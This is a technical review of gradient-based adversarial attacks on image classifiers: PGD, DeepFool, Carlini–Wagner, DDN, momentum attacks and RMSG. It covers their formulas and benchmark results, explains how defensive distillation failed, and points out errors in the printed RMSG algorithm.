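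Many papers ignore the distinction. Doldo and colleagues define the simplest form of PGD as starting at the original image, and so does *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025). Both definitions describe I-FGSM. Other papers distinguish the two methods differently. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) define I-FGSM with a step of $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps, which makes clipping to the budget unnecessary. The 2016 method used a fixed step and did need clipping. A reader comparing two "PGD" results has to check the starting point, the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

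The effect of the starting point depends on the network. Doldo and colleagues tested seven robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, making the attack jump to a new random point whenever it got stuck. The jumps lowered accuracy by at most about a third of a percentage point. On a network with masked gradients, as R+FGSM showed, starting away from the original image can more than double the error.

### Is the sign necessary?

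Classical projected gradient methods, which are much older than these attacks, follow the gradient itself. Mądry and colleagues used its sign because, they say, this makes the step size easier to choose. Using the sign also has a theoretical justification. As in FGSM, the sign step is the best one within an L-infinity limit if the loss is linear, and *Adversarial flows* (2024) treats it as the L-infinity form of normalised gradient descent.

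The objection to sign steps is that they discard the gradient's magnitude. Tao and colleagues observe that a sign step is a gradient step in which each pixel has its own step size, $\alpha/|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for that pixel, because dividing a number by its absolute value gives its sign. This step size grows as the gradient shrinks, so the attack does not slow down near a peak. Suppose each step moves a pixel by 0.2, and the loss is highest when the pixel is 0.3 above its original value. The pixel moves to 0.2 above that value, then 0.4, then back to 0.2, and keeps alternating. Sign steps can therefore fail to converge even on simple problems with a single peak.

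Doldo and colleagues show that, in practice, when PGD fails to fool a robust network, it often ends up in a loop on the edge of the budget. Since the same image always gives the same gradient, an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same steps forever. Stopping at the first repeat cut the number of steps by 42% to 92% on five robust ImageNet networks without changing the measured accuracy.

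The loops waste computation, but on ImageNet they seem to make PGD miss few adversarial examples. For four of the five networks, the accuracy measured with PGD was within 1% of the accuracy measured with the standard benchmark's ensemble of attacks, which includes versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. The gap reached 3% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on CIFAR-100, so plain PGD overstates robustness on those datasets.

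Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, found that simply removing the sign function from PGD made the attack weaker. After seven steps, a robust CIFAR-10 network classified 44.5% of the images correctly, compared with 43.2% under ordinary PGD. Only 59% of the pixel changes had reached the maximum allowed size, compared with 87% with the sign function, because pixels with small gradients hardly changed.

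They blame the clipping as well as the small steps. Suppose the budget is 8, and the raw gradient steps for one pixel are +20 and then −5. With clipping after each step, the pixel moves to +8 and then back to +3, so a weak second gradient undoes much of a strong first one. Their alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps an unclipped running total $u$ and clips only the copy that it gives to the network:

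$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \alpha\,\nabla_x J\big(x + \text{clip}_\varepsilon(u_t),\ y\big)$$

The total for that pixel goes to 20 and then 15, but the network receives +8 both times. The same CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 42.9%. Across 19 combinations of network and budget, RGD matched PGD in two and beat it in the other 17, by up to 1.15 percentage points.

So the sign is not necessary, but replacing it helps little in a white-box attack, and helps less as the number of steps grows. The experiments also support the practical argument for the sign. Yang and colleagues searched for PGD's best step size between 0.2 and 2 times the budget, but for raw gradients they had to search from 1 to 30,000 or more, because gradient lengths vary so much.

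RGD helped more with transfer, the weak point of iterative attacks since 2016. With a budget of 8/255 on ImageNet, examples made on a ResNet-50 fooled a DenseNet-121 59.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% for PGD. On CIFAR-10, RGD raised the rate for the same pair of architectures from 65.7% to 79.7%.

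## DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN, 2015 to 2018: reaching the nearest boundary

PGD searches for an adversarial example within a fixed distance of the original image. Measuring how far an image lies from the nearest decision boundary requires a minimum-distortion attack. The first such attack, L-BFGS, was too slow for large networks. DeepFool (2015) made the measurement fast by treating each boundary as a plane. The Carlini–Wagner attack (2016) found smaller changes but needed thousands of gradient calls. DDN (2018) came close to its results, and sometimes beat them, with about a hundred.

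### DeepFool's step for two classes

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start with a linear classifier for two classes, $f(x) = w^{\top}x + b$, which outputs one class where $f$ is positive and the other where it is negative. The boundary is the plane $f(x) = 0$. The shortest way to a plane is at right angles to it, which is the direction of $w$, so the smallest perturbation has the form $r = tw$. Setting $f(x + tw) = 0$ gives $f(x) + t\|w\|_2^2 = 0$, and therefore

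$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

A deep network's $f$ is curved, so DeepFool replaces $w$ with the gradient at the current image, takes the step, and repeats the calculation at the new image. This is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The formula gives both the direction and the length of each step, so the attacker does not need to search for a constant.

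Take an invented image of two pixels, $x = (0.8,\ 0.4)$, and a classifier $f(x) = x_1x_2 - 0.1$. Its gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$.

| Image | f | Gradient | Next step | Step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.800, 0.400) | 0.22 | (0.40, 0.80) | (−0.110, −0.220) | 0.246 |
| (0.690, 0.180) | 0.024 | (0.18, 0.69) | (−0.009, −0.033) | 0.034 |
| (0.681, 0.147) | 0.0003 | | | |

Here $f$ flattens out on the way to the boundary, so each step falls slightly short and the image never quite crosses. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this often happens in practice, so they multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across. In the example, the scaled perturbation has length 0.285 and changes the label.

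The nearest point on this boundary is (0.753, 0.133), at a distance of 0.271, so DeepFool's change is 5% longer than necessary. More steps would not move the result to a closer boundary point, because the step length is proportional to $|f|$, which is zero on the boundary, and the formula does not use the original image. DeepFool stops at the first change of label. DeepFool's designers call the method greedy and say that it may miss the smallest perturbation.

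### More than two classes

With several classes, every wrong class $k$ has its own boundary with the original class $y$. DeepFool estimates the distance to each one from the logits and their gradients:

$$d_k = \frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y\|_2}$$

It then steps to the closest boundary, which may not be that of the second most likely class. For example, if one class trails the top class by 1 and gains 2 on it per unit of distance, its boundary is 0.5 away, while the boundary of a class that trails by 2 but gains 10 per unit is 0.2 away.

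DeepFool needs a separate backward pass for each class, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, therefore lists the number of classes to test as one of DeepFool's settings. It also describes the attack as untargeted only.

For the L-infinity norm, the step becomes $\text{sign}(\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y)$ multiplied by $|z_k - z_y| / \|\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y\|_1$. This resembles an FGSM step, except that the method calculates the step size instead of using one chosen by the attacker.

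### How close DeepFool gets

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the average L2 distortion as a share of the image's own L2 norm:

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS | FGSM | DeepFool's time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 25% | 100% | 0.11 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% | 12% | 39% | 0.05 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 12% | 1.1 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 3.9% | 13% | 0.22 s |
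| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% | – | 3.5% | 0.51 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | – | 4.7% | 0.80 s |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. It matched or slightly beat L-BFGS on distortion and ran tens of times faster. The comparison with FGSM is less fair, because FGSM isn't designed to keep the L2 norm small and had to use one budget for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The L-infinity version of DeepFool needed between a third and just over half of FGSM's distortion in that norm.

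Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also fine-tuned the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five passes over adversarial training images. Training on DeepFool's examples increased the distance to the boundary by about 50% on MNIST and 40% for Network in Network. Training on FGSM's examples sometimes reduced that distance, and it raised the error on ordinary images in all four networks. They blame FGSM's oversized perturbations, which can turn a digit into a different digit. Doubling or tripling DeepFool's perturbations before training also made the network less robust, which supports this explanation.

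Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool to measure the robustness of networks trained on DeepFool's adversarial examples, but later tests suggest that it overestimates the robustness of adversarially trained networks. Rony and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN. DeepFool's successful examples had an average L2 distortion of 4.96. When they kept the smallest distortion that any of the three attacks found for each image, the average was 1.69. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the network's accuracy was 93.1% against DeepFool alone, but its true accuracy under attack is at most 67.3%.

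### The logit-margin loss

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty idea behind L-BFGS and minimised a sum of distance and loss, this time with the constant on the loss:

$$\min_r\ \|r\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+r)$$

They tried seven choices of $f$, intended to be zero or negative exactly when the network outputs the target class $t$. The one they adopted is the logit margin:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

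If the logits are 3, 1 and 0 and the target is the second class, the margin is 2. The margin reaches zero when the target's logit equals the largest of the other logits. With $\kappa = 0$, the usual setting, the loss stops decreasing at that point. A positive $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target's logit exceeds the largest other logit by $\kappa$.

The advantage over cross-entropy is easiest to see with two classes and an untargeted attack. Suppose the true class's logit leads by some amount, and compare how fast each loss changes for every unit of lead that the attack removes:

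| Lead of true class | Probability of true class | Slope of cross-entropy | Slope of logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Cross-entropy is about 11,000 times steeper at the boundary than at a lead of 10. A constant $c$ large enough to get the attack moving is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the optimiser should weigh distance against loss. With the margin, one value of $c$ can work throughout. Carlini and Wagner also checked this behaviour in real networks and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with correlations above 0.9.

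They apply the same argument to targeted attacks, where it is weaker because the cross-entropy of the target class is steep when the target's probability is close to zero. Zhang and colleagues consider it a suitable loss for targeted attacks, and Carlini and Wagner's own comparison on MNIST is consistent with this view. With random targets and clipping after each step, a loss built on the logarithm of the target's probability needed an L2 distortion of 3.47, against 3.41 for the logit margin. The loss they label cross-entropy needed 4.11. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of the seven, but it succeeded every time, whereas three losses built on plain probabilities failed in more than a quarter of attempts.

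### Keeping pixels in range

L-BFGS has a variant that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, but most optimisers don't. Clipping the image after every step can disrupt an optimiser that carries information from one step to the next, because clipping changes the image the optimiser produced. If the clipping is done inside the loss function instead, a pixel that has moved well past 1 has a gradient of zero, so the optimiser has no gradient to move it back.

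Carlini and Wagner instead optimise a new variable $w$, which can take any value, and calculate the image from it:

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$$

The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so every $w$ gives a valid image. A $w$ of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and a $w$ of 2 gives 0.98. The drawback is that the same small change in $w$ moves a pixel less when it is near black or white. A pixel at 0.98 moves less than a tenth as far as one at 0.5.

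This substitution is one of the attack's best-known features but adds little to its strength. In the MNIST comparison, the attack using the logit margin needed a distortion of 3.47 with the new variable, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss.

The choice of optimiser also mainly affected speed. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, which is common in training networks and sets a separate step size for each variable from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good adversarial examples but took longer.

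### Why the attack oscillates

The remaining difficulty is the constant. Take an invented case in which the boundary is 0.4 away and the margin, which starts at 4, falls by 10 per unit of distance $d$. The attack minimises

$$d^2 + c\,\max(4 - 10d,\ 0)$$

Inside the original class, the slope is $2d - 10c$. Beyond the boundary, the margin loss is zero and the slope is just $2d$, so only the distance term acts, and it pulls the image back towards the original. The next step inside the class pushes the image out again. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.01, the result depends on $c$ as follows:

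- With $c = 0.05$, the two forces balance at $d = 0.25$, and the attack never reaches the boundary.
- With $c = 0.1$, the image reaches the boundary and swings across it by less than 0.01.
- With $c = 1$, a step from 0.39 lands at 0.48. The image then takes ten steps to drift back over the boundary before the next push.

The best constant here is just above 0.08, but it depends on the distance to the boundary and the steepness of the margin, which the attacker doesn't know. Carlini and Wagner therefore search over 20 values of $c$ and allow 10,000 steps for each, which can take up to 200,000 gradient calls per image and target. They describe this as more than necessary, since Adam came close to its final result within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases. They also restart the attack from random points near the image, because a single run can end in a poor local minimum.

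Rony and colleagues counted the gradient calls made by a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that tries nine values of $c$ and stops a run early when it no longer improves. This version made 54,007 calls on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet.

### Results against earlier attacks

All the Carlini–Wagner attacks reached their target on every image tested. The average L2 distortions were:

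| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, any wrong class | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Carlini–Wagner, easiest wrong class | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Carlini–Wagner, random wrong class | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Carlini–Wagner, hardest wrong class | 2.60 | 0.51 | 2.22 |

On CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner forced the hardest wrong label with a smaller change than DeepFool needed to reach any wrong label, but the size of this gap is uncertain. When Rony and colleagues repeated the untargeted comparison with a different implementation of DeepFool and their own CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool needed a change of 0.180 and Carlini–Wagner needed 0.154.

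The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each run, it multiplies every pixel's change by the gradient of the loss at that pixel, which estimates how much the change contributed to the attack. It then resets the pixel that contributed least to its original value, keeps it fixed there, and repeats until the attack fails. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change instead would leave 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

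The L-infinity norm needs a different adjustment, because it depends only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, gradient descent reduces only the first until the second is larger, then reduces only the second, and keeps alternating between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold $\tau$, and lower $\tau$ by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

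This version improved less on earlier work. With random targets on MNIST, it needed a maximum pixel change of 0.16, compared with 0.19 for I-FGSM, and for the easiest target on CIFAR-10, I-FGSM did better (0.0078 against 0.0092). Carlini and Wagner write that they can give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of 1/255 or about 0.004. That fits their average for untargeted attacks, but random targets needed 0.006 and the hardest about 0.01, which is still only two or three brightness levels.

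### How defensive distillation failed

Carlini and Wagner built these attacks to test a particular defence. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had adapted distillation, a way of training one network to imitate another. Their version uses a softmax with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

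A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. Defensive distillation then has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for every training image, for example 0.6 for a 7 and 0.4 for a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same shape at the same temperature, with these probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

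Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to discourage overconfidence and make the network's output vary more smoothly around each image. In their tests, JSMA's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

Defensive distillation hid the gradient. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and Carlini and Wagner found that their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature is set back to 1, a lead of 5 over the other logits becomes a lead of 500. The other classes' probabilities are then around $e^{-500}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient vanishes too. But multiplying every logit by the same positive number does not change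 which is largest, so the scaling cannot move the decision boundary or make adversarial examples more distant.

In the same month as Papernot and McDaniel's report, Carlini and Wagner (2016) restored the gradients by dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax. Their paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, also slightly changed JSMA's scoring rule. Against the distilled network, the modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels, so the defended network was, if anything, easier to attack.

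JSMA also failed when it used the logits, whose gradients don't vanish. Carlini and Wagner suggest that distillation magnifies changes in irrelevant classes and so distorts the attack's pixel scores. That can't be the whole reason, because increasing all the derivatives by the same factor doesn't change how JSMA ranks pixels. Distillation must also have changed the logits' relative sensitivities.

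The attacks of August 2016 needed no adjustment to the defended network, because the logit margin bypasses the softmax altogether. They succeeded on every image, with these average distortions for random targets:

| Norm and dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 16 | 19 |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 |
| L2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
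| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. Their CIFAR-10 results show a slightly larger effect, with the L2 distortion rising by about 80% to 0.60. But that is still a change of less than three brightness levels per value, so the defence remained useless in practice.

In the original tests, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut JSMA's success rate on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%. With the new L2 attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05).

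High-confidence adversarial examples also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients. Carlini and Wagner generated them on an ordinary MNIST network with increasing values of $\kappa$ and tested them on the distilled one. Nearly all transferred at $\kappa = 40$, whereas transfer between two ordinary networks needed only $\kappa = 20$. The paper recommends this test for any new defence, including those that block gradients completely.

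FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the attacker divided the logits by $T$, and this result remained unexplained. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant to address its weaknesses.

### DDN: separating direction from distance

Carlini–Wagner uses most of its gradient calls to balance two goals, misclassification and a small perturbation, through a single constant. In November 2018, Rony and colleagues removed the constant. Their attack, decoupling direction and norm (DDN), uses the gradient only to choose a direction and sets the perturbation's length by a separate rule that depends on whether the last image fooled the network.

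Each untargeted step first moves along the normalised gradient of the cross-entropy loss:

$$u = r_{k-1} + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_2}$$

Normalising removes the problem of tiny gradients, so DDN can use cross-entropy without harm. The attack then updates the permitted distance $\varepsilon$ and rescales the perturbation to exactly that length:

$$\varepsilon_k = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{if the previous image fooled the network} \\ (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon_{k-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_k = \varepsilon_k\,\frac{u}{\|u\|_2}$$

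At each step, DDN projects the image onto a sphere around the original. The sphere shrinks if the current image is adversarial and grows if it is not. PGD instead keeps the image within a fixed region and may stop anywhere inside it. DDN finishes each step by clipping the pixels to the valid range and rounding them to the 256 levels of an image file. It returns the closest adversarial example it found.

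The radius starts at 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.05. Suppose the boundary is 1.08 away in whatever direction the attack is facing, and ignore clipping and rounding:

| Step | Did the previous image fool the network? | New radius | Does the new image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1.050 | No |
| 2 | No | 1.103 | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | 1.047 | No |
| 4 | No | 1.100 | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | 1.045 | No |

The first step always enlarges the radius, because DDN starts from the original image. Like Carlini–Wagner, DDN crosses the boundary back and forth, but its crossings refine the answer. Shrinking the radius once and growing it once multiplies it by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each successful radius is 0.25% smaller than the one before. In this example, the closest success after about 18 steps is within 0.1% of the true distance. The gradient also turns the perturbation towards directions in which the boundary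 is closer.

Rony and colleagues chose $\gamma$ so that 100 shrinkages could take the radius from 1 down to the smallest change an image file can record, which is one brightness level in one value. But the rule is slow when the boundary is very close. On CIFAR-10, where a typical distance is about 0.15, the radius needs nearly 40 steps to shrink that far.

### DDN's results

Rony and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. The table gives the average L2 distortion of the successful ones:

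| Attack | Gradient calls | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 25 to 98 | 1.97 | 0.180 | 0.380 |
| Carlini–Wagner, full search | 21,309 to 54,007 | 1.40 | 0.154 | 0.469 |
| Carlini–Wagner, four short runs | 60 to 100 | 1.74 | 0.192 | 1.581 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 1.46 | 0.150 | 0.383 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1.42 | 0.148 | 0.362 |

With 100 steps, DDN came within 5% of the full Carlini–Wagner search on MNIST and did better than it on the other two datasets. DDN attacked the 1,000 ImageNet images in ten minutes, while the full search took 35 hours. DDN's advantage over a shortened Carlini–Wagner attack is more convincing because Rony and colleagues tuned that attack's settings for each dataset but left DDN's unchanged.

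DeepFool did surprisingly well on ImageNet. It failed on 1.5% of the images, but its median distortion was lower than DDN's (0.27 compared with 0.32), even with failures counted as very large distortions. DDN's rounding to valid pixel values may account for some of that difference. On MNIST, however, DeepFool failed on a quarter of the images.

For random targets, Carlini–Wagner still found slightly smaller perturbations than DDN on the two smaller datasets, for example 0.280 against 0.287 for 1,000 steps of DDN on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, DDN needed 0.84 for random targets and 1.22 for the hardest of 100 targets. Carlini and Wagner had published 0.96 and 2.22, though for a different sample of images.

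DDN was also fast enough for adversarial training. Rony and colleagues trained on its examples, with a cap on their distortion, and then attacked the resulting networks with DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and DDN, counting an image as broken if any of the three succeeded within the budget:

| Network | MNIST, L2 budget 1.5 | CIFAR-10, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.8% | 0.1% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 67.3% | 56.1% |
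| Trained on DDN examples | 87.2% | 67.6% |

Mądry and colleagues had trained their networks against L-infinity attacks, while Rony and colleagues trained and tested in the L2 norm, so these accuracies don't show that DDN is better than PGD for training.

### First place in a black-box contest

Rony and colleagues entered the methods in the NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where they came first in untargeted attacks and third in both targeted attacks and robust models. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules. The contest used photographs of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes, and an attack's score was its median L2 distortion against the five best defences. If an attack found no adversarial example, the organisers substituted a uniform grey image. The untargeted track had 96 participants and the targeted track had 63.

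Attackers could submit up to 1,000 inputs per image and saw only the predicted label, so they did not have white-box access. Rony and colleagues calculated their perturbations on adversarially trained substitute networks and relied on them transferring to the target. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the entry that came second in the targeted track, reports that most winning attacks worked in a similar way, using variants of PGD and large groups of adversarially trained networks. The ranking is therefore better evidence that DDN's examples can transfer, with the right substitutes, than of how small a change DDN finds with full access.

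The organisers later tested the three winning defences, including the one by Rony and colleagues, with four gradient-based attacks that had full access. Only a small part of their gains over the baseline defences remained.

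## Momentum and RMSG, 2017 to 2019: using the history of gradients

I-FGSM and PGD calculate each step using only the gradient at the current image. Momentum iterative FGSM (MI-FGSM), first released in October 2017, adds up past gradients, which mainly helps its examples transfer to other networks. The root mean square gradient attack (RMSG), released in January 2019, scales each pixel's step according to how consistent the sign of its gradient has been. Xiao, Pun and Zhou reported that RMSG beat I-FGSM on ImageNet, but their algorithm can't work as printed and their evidence is weak.

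### A running sum of gradients

Iterated examples transfer poorly, as Kurakin and colleagues had found. To correct this, Dong, Liao and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient in I-FGSM with a running sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, gives every gradient the same overall weight. Without this, gradients from different steps would count unequally, because their lengths vary a lot. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how quickly the influence of past gradients fades. With $\mu = 0$, the attack is I-FGSM. With $\mu = 1$, which gave the best transfer, it adds up all the normalized gradients so far. The step size $\alpha$ is the budget divided by the number of steps, so the total change to the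 image can't exceed the budget.

Here is one pixel over five steps, with invented gradients scaled so that the average pixel's gradient has size 1:

| Step | Gradient | Running sum | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Brightens | Brightens |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Brightens | Brightens |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.9 | Darkens | Brightens |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.3 | Brightens | Brightens |
| 5 | −0.3 | 1.0 | Darkens | Brightens |

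I-FGSM leaves the pixel one step above its original value, while MI-FGSM takes it all the way to the edge of the budget. (In a real attack the two would visit different images and so meet different gradients.)

Dong and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 16 brightness levels and ten steps. These are the success rates of examples made on Inception v3:

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
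|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's transfer rates. It did not improve the white-box success rate on any of the four attacked networks, but I-FGSM already succeeded at least 98.6% of the time on all of them.

Transfer improved further when the attacker averaged the logits of several networks and attacked the combination. MI-FGSM examples made this way on three networks fooled Inception v3, which was not among them, 87.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for I-FGSM. Three networks hardened by ensemble adversarial training were more resistant. Even when the attacker combined six other networks, MI-FGSM fooled them only 23% to 40% of the time, about twice I-FGSM's rate. The team won both attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 adversarial competition with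 these methods.

### Why momentum helps transfer

Dong and colleagues think I-FGSM tends to get stuck in small regions that only the attacked network misclassifies, and that a steadier direction helps the image move past them. They found that successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it. Taking more steps gradually made I-FGSM's images less likely to fool other networks, but didn't have this effect on MI-FGSM's.

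In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured a much sharper decline. Examples made on ResNet-50 with I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 37.1% of the time when the attack took two steps, but 15.5% when it took 20. MI-FGSM examples also transferred less often as the number of steps grew, so momentum slows the decline but does not prevent it.

Another explanation, which Dong and colleagues also mention, is that momentum produces a larger L2 distortion within the same L-infinity budget, because pixels that keep moving in one direction end up further from where they started. *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm* (2021) compares seven attacks on four networks and finds that transfer rates closely follow L2 distortion. Attacks based on Adam ranked highest on both measures, and plain momentum ranked near the bottom on both. Giving attacks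 the same L-infinity budget is therefore not enough for a fair comparison of their transfer rates.

### RMSProp

RMSG takes its name and its main idea from RMSProp, an optimiser for training networks. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) credits it to Tieleman and Hinton and gives the rule, which applies to each weight $w$ separately. With $d_t$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, it is

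$$s_t = \gamma\, s_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\, d_t^2, \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{d_t}{\sqrt{s_t + \delta}}$$

Here $s_t$ is a running average of squared gradients in which older gradients count less, $\gamma$ is usually 0.9, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight with gradients consistently around 10 moves at about the same speed as one with gradients consistently around 0.1.

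Hinton's course slides at the University of Toronto describe RMSProp as the mini-batch version of using only the gradient's sign. Training computes each gradient on a small batch of examples, so gradients vary from batch to batch. Suppose a weight gets gradients of 1, 1, 1 and −3 from four batches. These sum to zero, so the weight should stay roughly where it is, but four sign steps would move it a net two steps in the direction that reduces the loss on the first three batches. In the lecture, which is transcribed on Amara, Hinton attributes this problem to dividing by a different magnitude for each batch. RMSProp divides by nearly the same number each time, so the −3 still produces a step about three times as large as each 1 does.

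An attack on one image has no batches, so the gradient is exact and changes only when the image does. The original reason for RMSProp therefore doesn't apply. An attacker might still want steps that depend on how a pixel's gradient has behaved, and RMSG is meant to provide them.

### RMSG's algorithm

Xiao and colleagues keep two running averages for each pixel. With $s_t$ now standing for the sign of the input gradient at step $t$, the printed algorithm is

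$$g_t = \gamma\, g_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\, s_t^2, \qquad m_t = \gamma\, m_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\, s_t$$

$$v_t = \mu\, v_{t-1} - \varepsilon\,\frac{s_t}{\sqrt{g_t - m_t^2} + \delta}$$

The adversarial image is $x + v$, and the loop runs until the predicted label changes. The constants are $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 10^{-7}$, and the averages presumably start at zero. The paper gives no value for $\mu$.

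The divisor resembles a standard deviation, because the average of squares minus the square of the average is a variance. In RMSProp, it measures how much the size and direction of the gradient vary. Here, however, the averages are of the gradient's sign, and a squared sign is 1 except in the rare case that the gradient is exactly zero. The average $g_t$ is therefore $1 - 0.9^t$ for every pixel, image and network, and the divisor doesn't depend on the gradient's size. Only $m_t$ differs between pixels, and it measures how consistently the sign has pointed one way.

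The divisor can be worked out by hand for a pixel whose sign never changes and for one whose sign flips at every step:

| Step | Step length, constant sign | Step length, alternating sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33ε | 3.33ε |
| 2 | 2.55ε | 2.29ε |
| 3 | 2.25ε | 1.95ε |
| 5 | 2.03ε | 1.58ε |
| 10 | 2.10ε | 1.24ε |
| 20 | 3.06ε | 1.07ε |

So RMSG favours consistent pixels, as momentum does, though the ratio is only 1.7 after ten steps. If the sign never changes, the variance eventually falls towards zero and the steps grow without any practical limit, reaching 14ε at step 50.

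Xiao and colleagues say that the attack makes smaller changes as it nears the decision boundary. The formula does this only if the gradient's signs start to flip there, because its size has no influence.

### Errors in the printed version

Every step in the table is longer than $\varepsilon$, which the paper defines as the size of the perturbation. The output is supposed to stay within that limit, but the algorithm as written does not clip it, so the code must have done so. If $\varepsilon$ in the step is the full budget, clipping makes the first step identical to FGSM, since every pixel reaches the limit. A pixel whose sign then flips would move $2.29\varepsilon$, enough to reach the opposite limit. The $\varepsilon$ in the step may instead be smaller, such as a tenth of the budget. Ten steps with a constant sign would still add up to 2.2 times the budget, so the attack needs clipping in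 either case.

The minus sign is a worse problem. Xiao and colleagues present this as the untargeted version, which should raise the loss for the original label. Subtracting the gradient's sign lowers that loss, so the network becomes more confident in the label and the loop would normally never end. This looks like a copying error from RMSProp, which has a minus sign because training minimises the loss. The printed rule could not have produced the success rates they report, and the same team's next paper has a plus sign in the corresponding place.

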